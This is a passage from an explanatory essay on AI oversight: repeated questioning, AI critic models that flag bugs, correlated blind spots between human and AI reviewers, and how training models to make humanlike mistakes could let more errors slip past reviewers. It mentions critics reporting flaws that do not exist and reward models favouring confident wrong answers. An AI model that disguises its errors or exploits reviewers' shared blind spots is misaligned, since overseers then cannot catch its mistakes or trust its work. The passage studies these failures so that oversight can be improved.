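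### Asking the same question again

Most questions have no formal statement to prove. Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. This can catch errors that depend on the wording, such as the sum that models got wrong when it was written as "Add 3913 and 92" but right when it was written as "3913 + 92 =". Nobody has to judge how an answer looks, but the method works only if the errors vary.

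Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 30% of the time. The table shows how often the majority of five answers would be wrong.

| How the errors behave | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| They vary at random on every question | 30% | 16% |
| The model is always wrong on 20% of questions and errs at random on the rest | 30% | 21% |
| The model is always wrong on the same 30% of questions | 30% | 30% |

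In the middle row, even a thousand answers per question would not bring the error rate below 20%.

Hägele and colleagues found that the share of a model's errors that varies from run to run grew with the length of its reasoning, so repeating a task might help most when the task is long. But long tasks often produce a report or a program, and two good reports can differ in every sentence, which makes a majority vote hard to define.

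Training for humanlike mistakes could make repeated questioning less useful as a check if it replaced scattered errors with stable misconceptions. A claim that cabbages eat goats may disappear when someone repeats the question, but a misconception should produce the same wrong answer each time. A reviewer could, however, predict stable misconceptions more easily than scattered errors.

### AI critics and invented flaws

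A different model can also read an answer and point out its errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early critic of this kind, trained at OpenAI. The researchers paid people to insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. Because the researchers knew where those bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had identified them.

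The critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On errors ChatGPT made by itself, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

More recent critics can produce more findings than people can check. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), while the other 174 were false alarms. If the remaining 21,119 have the same share of false alarms, they include about 1,900 more, though the reviewed ones may not be typical.

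The findings are worth reading because only 9% of them are false alarms. As with confessions, that share would probably be higher where real flaws are rarer. False alarms can also do harm when a reviewer believes one and changes something that was right.

Unlike Lean, a critic can be misled by an answer's appearance, just as the reward models were when they preferred confident wrong answers. A critic can still protect a human reviewer if the things that mislead it differ from those that mislead the reviewer.

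### When reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose a person misses 60% of a model's errors, an AI critic misses 50%, and the person rejects everything that either of them recognises as wrong. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation. With r = 0.5, the result is about 42%. The critic then saves the person from 18 of every 60 missed errors instead of 30, although it is as good as before when measured alone.

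Two AI critics may have more in common than a critic and a person. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right, so counting agreements isn't enough. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, they are halfway between the 82% expected by chance and complete agreement. The researchers' measure adjusts for chance agreement in a similar way and also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

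They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The study covers models up to early 2025, but LeGris and colleagues' tests of newer models on the ARC grid puzzles are consistent with this. Those models' successes matched one another's more closely than they matched people's. Both comparisons concern answering questions, and reviewers who fail on the same questions don't necessarily overlook the same errors in someone else's answers.

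If AI critics tend to miss the same errors, adding a mediocre human reviewer can help more than adding a second good critic. Suppose two AI critics each miss 50% of errors and their misses correlate at 0.7. Together they miss 42.5%. If a person who misses 60% replaces one of them, and that person's misses correlate with the remaining critic's at only 0.3, the pair misses about 37%, so a developer who chose reviewers by their individual miss rates would pick the worse pair.

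### Whether humanlike training would match human blind spots

Training a model to make humanlike mistakes could bring its errors closer to the ones its human reviewers miss. The chess models that copied many players kept the players' shared mistakes, and human raters who gave partial credit for plausibility would probably favour shared mistakes too. But training that changed only the form of errors might not change where they occur, and on the grid puzzles humanlike form and humanlike location didn't go together. Nobody has measured how training for humanlike mistakes affects the errors that reviewers miss.

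Training AI to make humanlike mistakes could greatly increase the number of errors that go uncaught. If a person misses 10% of 100 odd-looking errors, as in the earlier example, and an independent critic misses 50%, only 5 get past both. If training disguises all 100 so that the person misses 60%, and the critic still misses 50%, 30 get past both, or 42 if the critic's misses correlate with the person's at 0.5. To get back to 5, an independent critic would have to miss no more than about 8% of the disguised errors.

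The critic's training therefore matters too. If people reward it for critiques they find convincing, it may learn to look for the flaws people already notice. Training it on planted errors with known locations avoids some of this problem, but in McAleese and colleagues' experiment, people came up with the bugs. Proofs that Lean rejects could supply other errors. Some of these proofs fail only because of a technicality in the code, but the rest contain real gaps and wrong steps, including some that no human reader would have noticed.
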